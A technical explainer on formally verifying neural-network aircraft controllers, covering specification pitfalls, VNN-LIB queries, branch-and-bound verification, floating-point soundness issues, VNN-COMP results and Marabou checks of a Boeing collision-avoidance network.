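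They could call this an error because the table defines the correct advice. The table may be wrong about real aircraft, but engineers can look up any encounter in it. Boeing's landing assistant has no such reference, only the outcomes of simulated runs, and two runs that pass through the same state can end differently. Developers could restart the simulator many times from one state and count the collisions, but that would only estimate the risk at that state, and the estimate would depend on the simulator's assumptions about drivers. Someone still has to decide what the assistant should do across a whole region of states.

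### How specifications go wrong

A tool can prove a property even if the property is badly written. Even the simplest form of local robustness has a problem, because it applies one ε to quantities in different units. Kouvaros and colleagues do not state the units of Boeing's inputs. If they are metres, degrees and metres per second, ε = 1 allows an error of one metre in position, though GPS errors can be larger. It also allows an error of one metre per second in a truck's speed, which puts the truck 30 metres from its predicted position after half a minute. If headings were in radians, the same ε would allow an error of 57 degrees.

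Rescaling the inputs doesn't solve this. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the scales for a common version of those networks. At those scales, a change of 0.01 in a rescaled input equals about 600 feet for distance, 3.6 degrees for angles, and 11 or 12 feet per second for speeds. A better specification gives each input its own εᵢ, based on the accuracy of that input's sensor.

A larger box can also contain inputs for which the other decision is right. Suppose a truck is 20 seconds from a collision on the runway. If it drove 1.5 metres per second faster, it would be 30 metres farther along when the aircraft arrived, and perhaps safely across. The network should then continue, but doing so would violate the robustness property. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect this explains some of the counterexamples Venus found around collision cases. Developers can run each counterexample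 in the simulator to see whether a collision follows.

Some boxes contain states that cannot occur. Suppose a developer added the distance between aircraft and vehicle as a ninth input. Separate limits on the nine inputs would allow a state in which the coordinates place the vehicle 100 metres away but the distance input is 3 kilometres. The exact relation between the coordinates and the distance involves squares, so a tool that accepts only linear conditions cannot enforce it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes a similar problem with yes-or-no inputs. If 0 means that the aircraft is airborne and 1 that it is on the ground, the usual condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 also allows 0.97, which represents neither state.

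Including impossible states in a property can cause false alarms, but the proof still covers the real states included with them. Omitting real states is more dangerous, and property 3 omits some. Headings in ACAS Xu run from −π to π radians, so an intruder flying straight at the ownship can have a relative heading near either end of the range. Property 3 includes only headings of at least 3.10, so a proof of it does not cover an intruder at −3.12, which is as close to head-on as one at 3.12.

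The specification also includes the list of networks each property applies to. Katz and colleagues excluded three of the 45 networks from property 3. In all three, the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation would last at least another 60 seconds, so "clear of conflict" may well be right even with an intruder directly ahead. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, applies the property to all 45. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* did the same and recorded violations on exactly those three. A reader who saw only "violated" could mistake a change in the specification for a defect in the networks.

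People also make mistakes when they convert real units into the rescaled numbers a network receives. A tutorial for Vehicle, a language designed to automate this conversion, checks property 3 on one of the three excluded networks and reports a counterexample. But it labels feet as metres and divides the ownship's speed by 1,200 instead of the network's 1,100. The reported speed is 980 feet per second, but the network received a number corresponding to about 950, which is outside the property's region. The counterexample therefore does not show a violation, though the tutorial's verdict is probably right because MathWorks also found a violation on that network.

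Even when its units are right, a region rule needs a justified boundary. Property 1 starts at a distance of 55,947.691 feet. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* gives the same limit as 0.6 in rescaled units, which suggests that somebody picked a round number in the network's units rather than a distance that matters in flight. Property 2 has the same region and failed on 35 of 36 networks. The developers then judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That may be reasonable, but an assessor should be wary of any requirement that changes after the network has failed it.

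Julian and colleagues derived their boundaries from flight dynamics. For each piece of vertical advice, they calculated where the aircraft could be after following it for one second, and then where the strongest climb or descent could take it. If at least one of those manoeuvres avoids the intruder, the advice is "safeable". The rule forbids the network from giving unsafeable advice when safeable advice exists. The boundaries are curves, so the researchers replaced them with straight lines, placed so that the unsafe region could only grow. They found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 queries, about 9 percent. Some of these may lie in the added margin and be harmless, but if the tool found no counterexample for a query, there is none in the original region either.

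### A complete rule for the landing assistant

A region rule for Boeing's assistant might assume a runway 23 metres wide. Positions are in metres from the landing threshold, positive in the direction of landing, and a heading of 0 degrees points down the runway. The numbers below are invented and assume that the network takes its inputs in these units.

The assistant must command a go-around whenever the Caravan and a vehicle both meet the following conditions. The Caravan is 600 to 1,000 metres short of the threshold, within 10 metres of the centreline, within 3 degrees of the runway heading, and flying at 35 to 45 metres per second. The vehicle is 200 to 500 metres beyond the threshold, within 5 metres of the centreline, and moving at no more than 0.1 metres per second.

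At a constant speed, the aircraft would reach the vehicle in 18 to 43 seconds. In that time the vehicle could move at most 4.3 metres, so it would still be on the runway. If the rule allowed speeds of up to 1 metre per second, the vehicle could be gone before the aircraft arrived, and a go-around might be unnecessary. The 600-metre limit is supposed to leave the aircraft enough room to climb over the vehicle, but someone with the Caravan's performance data would have to confirm that it does.

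Most verifiers read properties in a text format called VNN-LIB. In version 1.0, the rule looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)  ; aircraft: metres past threshold
(declare-const X_1 Real)  ; aircraft: metres from centreline
(declare-const X_2 Real)  ; aircraft: heading, degrees
(declare-const X_3 Real)  ; aircraft: speed, m/s
(declare-const X_4 Real)  ; vehicle: metres past threshold
(declare-const X_5 Real)  ; vehicle: metres from centreline
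(declare-const X_6 Real)  ; vehicle: heading, degrees
(declare-const X_7 Real)  ; vehicle: speed, m/s
(declare-const Y_0 Real)  ; final sum, before the sigmoid

(assert (and (>= X_0 -1000.0) (<= X_0 -600.0)))
(assert (and (>= X_1 -10.0) (<= X_1 10.0)))
(assert (and (>= X_2 -3.0) (<= X_2 3.0)))
(assert (and (>= X_3 35.0) (<= X_3 45.0)))
(assert (and (>= X_4 200.0) (<= X_4 500.0)))
(assert (and (>= X_5 -5.0) (<= X_5 5.0)))
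(assert (and (>= X_6 -180.0) (<= X_6 180.0)))
(assert (and (>= X_7 0.0) (<= X_7 0.1)))

(assert (<= Y_0 1.0987))
```

The last line describes the failure because a VNN-LIB query is satisfiable when some input meets every line. The person writing the property therefore has to reverse the output condition by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. A result of "unsat" means that no such input exists and the rule holds. The limit is ln 3 rounded up, so "unsat" still guarantees a go-around. A result of "sat" comes with eight input values for which the assistant would either continue or exceed its threshold by less than the rounding.

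If the author forgot to reverse the last line, "sat" would mean only that the assistant goes around for at least one of these inputs. If the author swapped two limits so that no input could satisfy both, the tool would return "unsat" for any network. To check for this, the author can delete the last line and rerun the query, which should return "sat".

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 of the format never formally defined its syntax, and that different tools came to accept incompatible variants. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 that December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The new version defines both the syntax and its meaning. Users can now declare two copies of the same network in one query, which is necessary for checking monotonicity. They must also state the type of number. If they choose "real", the tool may treat the network's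 arithmetic as exact, although the computer on the aircraft will round.

An assistant that always goes around would pass this rule, so the specification also needs at least one rule that requires continuing. For example, the assistant must continue when the aircraft is in the same region and a vehicle is parked 300 to 1,000 metres to the side of the runway. The query would change the limits on X_5 and end with (assert (>= Y_0 1.0986)), this time rounding ln 3 down.

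## Verifying the network on its own

A verifier must prove or disprove a property for every input in a region. This is possible for ReLU networks because, once each unit is fixed as on or off, the final sum g(x) is linear, and its largest and smallest values over a box are easy to find. The difficulty is the number of on-off combinations, which could in principle reach 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, for the 256 hidden units in Boeing's network.

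Venus, the verifier that Kouvaros and colleagues used, turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The constraints describe a violation of the property, and the commercial solver Gurobi searches for values that satisfy them all.

### From network to constraints

The verifier starts by working out how far each unit's sum z can vary. For a first-layer unit with weights w₁ to w₈ and bias b, and a box that extends ε in every direction from x₀, the limits are

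w·x₀ + b ± ε(|w₁| + … + |w₈|)

The verifier applies the ReLU to these limits and uses the results to bound the next layer, and so on up to the output.

If a unit's sum is positive throughout the box, the unit simply passes it on, and if the sum is always negative, the unit outputs zero. Only a unit whose range includes both signs is uncertain. For each uncertain unit, with lower limit l and upper limit u, the "big-M" method adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints on the unit's output h:

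h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ uδ

h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z, so the unit is on. When δ = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and the unit is off. In each case the other upper limit is too loose to matter. Here u and −l are the large constants that make it loose, traditionally called M.

Venus does not support the sigmoid at the output, so Kouvaros and colleagues left it out and compared g with ln(λ/(1 − λ)), which is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when λ = 0.75. This would not work for sigmoids in the hidden layers, which a verifier usually has to approximate.

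### A two-unit example

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

g = h₁ + h₂ − 1

Suppose the assistant should continue everywhere in this box, so that g must never exceed ln 3.

Both sums range from −2 to 2, so both units are uncertain and each can output at most 2. Adding the two maximums gives g ≤ 3, which does not settle the question. The bound is loose because z₁ and z₂ cannot both equal 2, since z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and z₂ only when x₂ = −1.

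The solver can do better by temporarily letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on h then combine into h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Applying this limit to both units gives g ≤ x₁ + 1, which is at most 2 and still above ln 3. One solution that reaches 2 is x = (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5. But both sums equal 1 at that input, so the real units would output 1 each and g would be 1. This solution exceeds ln 3 only in the relaxed problem, so it is not a counterexample.

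It therefore splits the problem according to the state of a unit:

| Case | Limit on g | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 off | z₂/2, at most 1 | No violation |
| Unit 1 on | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, at most 2 | Undecided, so split again |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 on | 2x₁ − 1, at most 1 | No violation |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | x₁ + x₂ − 1, at most 1 | No violation |

Since g never exceeds 1, the property holds. This procedure, called branch and bound, didn't need to split the "unit 1 off" case because a single limit covered both states of unit 2. A verifier can finish on a large network only if it closes most branches early this way.

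If the threshold λ were 0.5, the limit on g would be ln 1 = 0. The input (1, 0) would then be a real counterexample, with g = 1 and a collision score of 0.73.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Neither is enough alone, because a tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound and one that reported every property as true would be complete. For a landing assistant, an unsound tool could approve a controller that fails to detect a vehicle, while a sound but incomplete one might only fail to approve a good controller.

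Branch and bound is sound and complete if the arithmetic is exact, but it can take a very long time. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, but no known algorithm can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network.

A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, which helps explain why verification is hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that Edoardo Manino built this way. The task in each puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short conditions. Half of the network evaluates the conditions, and the other half rejects any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every such puzzle quickly,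 and computer scientists have searched for decades without finding a method that can.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, though. Isac notes that the search tree can grow exponentially with the number of units, but that choosing splits well and eliminating branches early often keep the running time reasonable.

Bound propagation is the main way to eliminate branches with little computation. It replaces each uncertain ReLU with two straight lines, one never below it and one never above it. The verifier then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has a bound on g in terms of the inputs alone. In the two-unit example, the upper line is (z + 2)/2, and substitution gives g ≤ x₁ + 1 without calling a solver. The method is sound and runs well on graphics processors, but it is incomplete and could not have proved the example on its own.

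The strongest current tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, for instance, adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to tighten the limits, and accounts for the on-off conditions from each split. For networks with few inputs, a verifier can also split the input box, because smaller boxes leave fewer units that could be either on or off.

### What Venus found in the landing assistant

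Kouvaros and colleagues took 50 snapshots in which Boeing's network correctly predicted a collision and 50 in which it correctly predicted none. For each snapshot, they used Venus to check whether the score stayed on the same side of 0.75 under any change of up to ε in each of the eight inputs.

| ε | Safe samples with a stable decision | Collision samples with a stable decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
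| 0.1 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 0.2 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 1 | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| 1.5 | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Proofs took about 0.1 seconds on average, and counterexamples took less than 0.4 seconds. The study does not report how many units were uncertain in these queries, but the speed suggests there were few.

Every failure changes a go-around to a landing, which is the more dangerous direction. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest this is because continuing is correct for some of the altered inputs. That is plausible for the three samples that failed only at ε = 1 or above, but less convincing for the two that failed at 0.05. If the inputs are in metres and metres per second, 0.05 is a shift of five centimetres and a speed change that moves a vehicle 1.5 metres in half a minute.

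Those two samples probably had scores very close to 0.75. They may even have started below it, because the study does not give the threshold for counting a prediction as correct. If that threshold was 0.5, a sample that scored 0.6 would count as correct and then fail at every ε. Publishing the 100 original scores would settle this.

Kouvaros and colleagues then took 50 snapshots from collision runs and changed one input at a time by up to 1. Three snapshots failed when the intruder's speed changed, and one failed for each of the other seven inputs. They conclude that the network seems less robust to errors in the intruder's speed, and suggest that a slower intruder might avoid the collision.

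The evidence for this is thin, since the difference is two samples out of 50. The seven identical results may also be due to snapshots that the network had already misclassified. The study does not report whether the network classified all 50 correctly, and a misclassified snapshot would fail all eight checks even with its inputs unchanged. Still, the intruder's speed would be a sensible place to look first, because a small error in speed grows into a large error in position.

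### How much of the problem these checks cover

All 50 collision samples were snapshots that the network already classified correctly, so the 45 stable ones do not show that it detects 90 percent of collisions. Even for such snapshots, 50 is a small sample. If they were random and independent, then at 95 percent confidence, no failures in 50 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent, and five failures with a rate of about 3 to 22 percent.

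The volume the proofs cover depends on the scale of the inputs, which the study does not state. The results do rule out a scale on which every input runs from 0 to 1, because a box extending 1.5 in each direction would then contain every possible input, and the network's decisions could not be stable around both safe and collision samples.

The same reasoning rules out inputs that range from −1 to 1. A box in which the network always continues cannot overlap one in which it always goes around, so at ε = 1.5 each of the 50 safe samples must differ from each of the 45 stable collision samples by at least 3 in some input. Inputs between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. The inputs seem more likely to be in physical units such as metres.

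Suppose, then, that positions are in metres, headings in degrees and speeds in metres per second. Each box is 3 units wide. The simulator's square is 10,000 metres wide, so a box covers 3/10,000 of the range of each of the four map coordinates. For headings the fraction is 3/360. If speeds range over 50 metres per second for the aircraft and 30 for the vehicle, 100 boxes cover

100 × (3/10,000)⁴ × (3/360)² × (3/50) × (3/30) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁹

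of the input space. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of that space has nothing to do with landing. A narrower one might include only aircraft within a 3-kilometre by 20-metre approach corridor, with headings within a 6-degree range and speeds within a range of 10 metres per second, and vehicles in an area of 1,000 by 200 metres. The 100 boxes would still cover only about one part in 12 billion.

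Testing more snapshots would not close a gap of this size. A region rule covers much more with each query. The previous section's rule for a stationary vehicle on the runway covers about 8 million times the volume of one of these boxes. But it would be harder to prove, since more units would be uncertain across a larger region. Kouvaros and colleagues did not test any such rules.

### The image classifier

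The same study shows how quickly verification can become more demanding. Boeing had also trained an image classifier to recognise vehicles and people and to report anything else as a novel object. The classifier has about 100,000 neurons and takes 195,075 input values, from images of 255 × 255 pixels in three colours. Boeing chose the classifier's thresholds to balance a false-alarm rate of 20 percent against an overall error rate of 30 percent.

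Venus at first ran out of memory or time just preparing the problem. Kouvaros and colleagues rewrote the encoding to exploit the fact that each neuron in an image network depends on only a small part of the layer before it. They then tested 20 correctly classified images, allowing two hours for each query:

| ε | Proved stable | Counterexample found | No answer in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
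| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proofs at the smallest ε took 2,500 seconds on average, roughly 25,000 times as long as those for the landing assistant. In one of the counterexamples at ε = 0.01, the network classified a vehicle as a novel object.

The proofs are also limited to very small changes in pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Any two different 8-bit images differ by at least that much in some pixel, so a proof at 0.0001 or 0.001 covers no other image that an 8-bit camera could produce. The counterexamples at 0.01 matter more because they need changes of only about two brightness steps.

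### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved considerably since 2021. The best evidence comes from the VNN-COMP competitions, whose organisers run the tools on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. Vibecheck came a close second in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, including those that Reluplex had not solved in 2017. Boeing's landing assistant has slightly fewer ReLUs than an ACAS Xu network, so current tools could probably prove or disprove many region rules for it. However, its three additional inputs would make splitting the input box less efficient.

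Four tools also found counterexamples for all 50 queries in a new set that tests monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks. This result is encouraging for developers who want to write monotonicity properties, though finding a counterexample can be much easier than proving that none exists.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. But Ladner and colleagues report that it solved only 38 of 60 queries about classifiers for much smaller images, the best result of any tool. Those queries were deliberately hard, and 18 of them came from cases that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

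*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance that found no tool both complete and scalable. The competition results show that tools can now handle much larger problems, but they do not overturn that conclusion. A small network such as Boeing's is a good candidate for a complete proof. Whether an image network is also a good candidate depends on how developers trained it and how large a change the property allows.

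### When the verifier is wrong

Rounding can lead even a verifier that is sound in theory to approve a false property. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1 when a computer works from left to right.

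Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding can invalidate a guarantee. They found images that a real implementation misclassified even though a complete MILP-based verifier had ruled out any such error. Szász and colleagues built networks to behave differently on different computers, and every verifier they tested gave a false guarantee for some of these networks. Both results involve deliberate attacks, so they do not show how often rounding would matter in a network that nobody had tampered with.

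Developers of a landing assistant could allow for ordinary rounding errors by requiring a margin. If they can show that the aircraft's computer calculates g to within 0.001, they can use the verifier to try to prove g > ln 3 + 0.001 wherever the assistant must go around. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation can also give a guarantee for the deployed network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as that network. Matching these is probably easier on an aircraft, where developers can fix the processor and software, than on a graphics processor that may add numbers in a different order each time.

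Rounding has even made the competition difficult to score. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers scored the 2025 results twice, once with no tolerance for rounding and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect answers rose from 0 to 19 for a tool called NNV and from 55 to 437 for another called SobolBox. In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on a counterexample's inputs. They still accepted a counterexample whose output missed the violation condition by up to 0.0001, but did not use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

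Ordinary programming errors are the other cause. In the 2026 regular track, the organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 94 answers, nnenum for 58 and α,β-CROWN for one, while Vibecheck and PyRAT had no penalties. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 penalised answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. For a safety assessment, a false proof is far worse, because an engineer can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it.

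Some errors are also hard for a competition to detect. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers, a type of image network, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but a tool that wrongly approved everything could have achieved the same score, because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. Other benchmarks now contain hidden counterexamples to catch this kind of mistake, and α,β-CROWN's one penalty came from a benchmark that its own developers had designed for this purpose.

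A better safeguard would be for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Isac's tutorial on the verifier Marabou describes an option for this, and the competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every tool. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, not the thousands of lines of optimised code that searched for the proof.

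## Checking an avoidance controller against a separation rule

Kouvaros and colleagues checked whether slight changes to the landing assistant's inputs change its decision, but not whether that decision keeps two aircraft apart. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) came closer to checking separation in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, a paper for the NASA Formal Methods symposium. They checked whether a network could steer an aircraft to within 2,000 metres of another, the required separation, when a different turn would have kept them farther apart.

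The network, also from Boeing, turns the ownship away from an intruder and then back towards its original route. It handles general encounters between two aircraft in flight, not landings, and none of its inputs describes a runway. Its 2,000-metre separation rule would be far too strict near a runway, but the method could transfer to a landing controller with a different rule.

### How Boeing trained the network

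The network receives eight numbers. Three are distances from the ownship: to the intruder, to the ownship's starting position, and to the straight route from there to its goal. One compares the intruder's speed with the ownship's. The other four are angles, giving the intruder's bearing, its relative heading, the bearing of the goal and the direction of the route. Two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units lead to a single sum y, and the turn rate in degrees per second is

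ω = 3 tanh(y)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the ownship never turns faster than 3 degrees per second. Positive values mean right turns. The network has 4,801 weights and biases, about a quarter as many as the landing assistant has.

Boeing trained the landing assistant on labelled snapshots, but used reinforcement learning for this network. The network controls a simulated aircraft, each run receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the network towards actions that led to higher rewards. Engineers don't have to specify the right turn for each situation, but they then have no table of right answers to compare the network with, whereas they had one for ACAS Xu.

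In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained the controller by awarding 100 points for a run if the ownship avoided the intruder and returned to its route, deducting 10 if it avoided the intruder but did not return, and deducting 100 if it came too close. Both aircraft started on an imaginary circle and flew towards its centre, which made conflicts likely. The intruder never reacted to the ownship or changed its plans. Training lasted 100 million one-second steps, or about three years of simulated flight.

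In a test of more than 10,000 random encounters, the controller avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 percent of the time. In most of the failures, the aircraft had started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues still consider the failure rate too high to use the controller without a separate safety layer.

The average score in training was only 75. If each run earned exactly one of the three rewards, that average corresponds to full success in about 77 to 88 percent of runs. The training and test figures don't necessarily conflict, because training runs may have been harder than the test runs and reinforcement learning deliberately makes the network try poor actions. But they show how much a success rate depends on which encounters the developers choose.

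The 98 percent figure may not apply to the network that Liu and colleagues analysed, because Boeing trained several versions. Liu and colleagues chose one that controls only direction, at a fixed speed. Osipychev and colleagues describe hidden layers of 256 units and a required separation of 1,000 metres.

### Reducing separation to a linear condition

To prove that two aircraft never come within 2,000 metres of each other, a developer would normally have to follow every possible flight forward in time. Liu and colleagues note that this problem is undecidable in general when a network controls nonlinear motion. They instead examined the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. If the distance is never shrinking at that moment, the aircraft can never get closer.

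Let β be the intruder's bearing, measured clockwise from the ownship's nose, and let ψ be the intruder's heading minus the ownship's. The ownship turns at rate ω for a short time Δt. Two angles then determine how the distance d changes:

φ = β − ωΔt, between the ownship's new heading and the line to the intruder

α = β − ψ, between the intruder's heading and the same line

The ownship moves along that line towards the intruder at v₀ cos φ, where v₀ is its speed. The intruder, at speed vᵢ, moves away along it at vᵢ cos α. For a short step, the distance therefore changes at the rate

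ḋ = vᵢ cos α − v₀ cos φ

and the aircraft are closing when ḋ is negative.

A verifier such as Marabou could not use this condition directly because cosines are not linear. Liu and colleagues therefore assumed that both aircraft fly at the same speed v, which gives ḋ = v(cos α − cos φ). Between 0 and 180 degrees, the cosine falls as the angle grows, so ḋ is negative exactly when α > φ. Substituting the definitions gives β − ψ > β − ωΔt, or

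ωΔt > ψ

The condition no longer depends on the bearing or the speed. With an intruder on the right, the aircraft get closer if the ownship ends up pointing farther to the right than the intruder.

Suppose that both aircraft fly at 60 metres per second, the intruder is at a bearing of 60 degrees, and its heading is 1 degree to the right of the ownship's. The network turns the ownship 2 degrees to the right in one second. Then φ = 58°, α = 59°, and

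ḋ = 60 × (cos 59° − cos 58°) ≈ 60 × (0.5150 − 0.5299) ≈ −0.9 metres per second

The turn exceeds the relative heading (2 > 1), and the aircraft move closer together. If the ownship had kept its heading, the distance between them would have grown at about 0.9 metres per second.

Because the simulation uses one-second steps, the ownship can turn by at most 3 degrees in each. Liu and colleagues concluded that the network's output matters only when ψ is between −3 and 3 degrees. Whatever the output, the aircraft move closer together when ψ is below −3 degrees and farther apart when it is above 3. The researchers therefore limited the search to losses of separation that the network could have avoided.

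Marabou did not support tanh at the time, so Liu and colleagues removed it and converted each limit on the turn rate into a limit on y, much as Kouvaros and colleagues had done with the landing assistant's sigmoid. In the worked case, a turn of more than 1 degree per second means tanh(y) > 1/3, or y > 0.347. The inputs also depend on one another, because the distance to the route equals the distance to the starting position multiplied by the sine of the angle to the goal. This relation is nonlinear, so Liu and colleagues fixed the angle in each query to make it linear. At 30 degrees, for example, the distance to the route is half the distance to the starting position.

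Engineers repeating the analysis today would have more options. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes support for tanh and sigmoid functions. Marabou encloses the curve between linear limits and tightens them when a proposed solution does not lie on the curve. This is mainly useful for networks with such functions in their hidden layers. Marabou can also divide a query among several processors by splitting the input ranges, its default method for networks with up to ten inputs.

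### What Marabou found

Liu and colleagues sampled intruder bearings between 0 and 180 degrees, and Marabou found a violation at every sampled bearing. In each case, the network selected a turn that brought the aircraft closer to the intruder when another turn would not have.

They suspect the network was trained on too few of these situations. The simulator would rarely have placed the aircraft exactly 2,000 metres apart on nearly parallel headings, so mistakes in that position would have had little effect on the average reward.

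A single violation is minor. When the headings are so nearly parallel, two aircraft flying at 60 metres per second can close at no more than about 6 metres per second, so one wrong output reduces their separation by at most about 6 metres out of 2,000. The network could then turn hard the other way and stop the closing within about two seconds. The danger is that it might keep turning the wrong way, which the check does not cover.

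Liu and colleagues also tested robustness at five arbitrary points by checking how far the inputs could move before the turn changed direction. At one point, a change of 0.02 was enough to turn a strong left into a right. The network's inputs are rescaled, with angles running from −1 to 1, so 0.02 is 3.6 degrees in each angle. In the relative-speed input, it is 2 percent of the ownship's speed. An error of 3.6 degrees in the bearing of an intruder 2,000 metres away would misplace it by about 126 metres, which is a fairly large error for a working GPS-based position report.

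Some change of direction is also unavoidable because the network is a continuous function. If it turns left in some situations and right in others, its output must pass through zero in between, and a tiny change in the inputs near that point can reverse the turn. A reversal from a slight left to a slight right would matter little, but going from a strong left to a right within 0.02 is more worrying, because an aircraft near that point could swing back and forth as its measurements vary.

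The third part of the analysis used region rules for six encounters, similar to those in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023). The ownship starts on course in each encounter. The last column gives an interpretation of what a violation would mean in flight.

| Scenario | Expected response | Meaning of a violation |
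|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Turn | The ownship keeps flying at an aircraft that is approaching it |
| Overtake, intruder approaching from behind | Turn | The ownship leaves the avoiding to the faster aircraft |
| Parallel, same direction, close | Do not fly towards the intruder | The ownship drifts into its neighbour |
| Parallel, opposite direction, dangerously close | Do not fly towards the intruder | The ownship turns across the intruder's path |
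| Intruder dangerously close on the right | Turn left | The ownship holds course or turns right |
| Intruder far away | Stay on course, with no strong turn | The ownship makes a needless manoeuvre |

The network violated the expectation in five of the six encounters. It presumably met it in the one where the aircraft fly parallel in the same direction, because Cofer reports in slides from May 2023 that the ownship always turned away from an intruder flying the same way within 2,750 metres.

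The count of five weights very different failures equally. An unnecessary turn when the intruder is far away wastes time, while flying straight in a head-on encounter could be fatal. In the overtaking case, US rules give the slower aircraft the right of way and require the faster one to go around it. The expected left turn away from an intruder on the right is also debatable, because that intruder has the right of way too, and turning right to pass behind it can be better if there is room.

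The head-on rule, by contrast, is too lenient. It allows a turn in either direction, although US regulations require both pilots to turn right. If the network turned left while the other pilot turned right, the aircraft could remain on a collision course.

The width of each region also affects the result, since one bad input anywhere inside it counts as a violation. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues borrowed the scenario method for a simulated car. Marabou ruled out all six specified dangerous outputs, but the checks used individual snapshots from successful parking runs, not ranges of inputs. Running the network once on each snapshot would have given the same answers. The parking controller's better score is therefore no evidence that it is safer than Boeing's.

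### How far the boundary check can be trusted

In principle, the boundary check could cover flights of any length without calculating any of them. For that to work, the distance would have to be steady or growing in every situation that can occur at 2,000 metres. Liu and colleagues checked only 6 of the 360 degrees of relative heading, the band in which they expected the network's choice to matter.

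Most dangerous encounters lie outside that band. A network could pass the boundary check and still lose separation in every head-on encounter. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 60 metres per second each are closing at 120 metres per second when they reach the boundary, and no turn in the next second can prevent a violation. The ownship has to turn much earlier, because a 90-degree turn at 3 degrees per second takes 30 seconds, during which the intruder flies 1,800 metres.

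The band also leaves out some violations that the network could avoid, because the step from cosines to angles assumes that α is between 0 and 180 degrees. Suppose the intruder is 10 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose and its heading is 20 degrees to the right of the ownship's, so that α = −10°. According to the simplified rule, the distance must grow because the relative heading is more than 3 degrees. But at 60 metres per second, the aircraft approach each other at about 0.3 metres per second if the ownship turns right by 2 degrees, and separate at about 0.4 if it turns left by 2 degrees. The violations that Marabou found are still valid, but if it had found none, violations like this one could still have existed.

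The assumption of equal speeds restricts the check further. In the worked case, the ownship could turn up to 1 degree to the right without getting closer to the intruder. If the intruder flew at 55 metres per second instead of 60, the ownship would have to turn at least 1.8 degrees to the left to avoid getting closer. The network's training covered speeds from 50 to 70 metres per second, so a proof for equal speeds would have applied to only a small part of its inputs.

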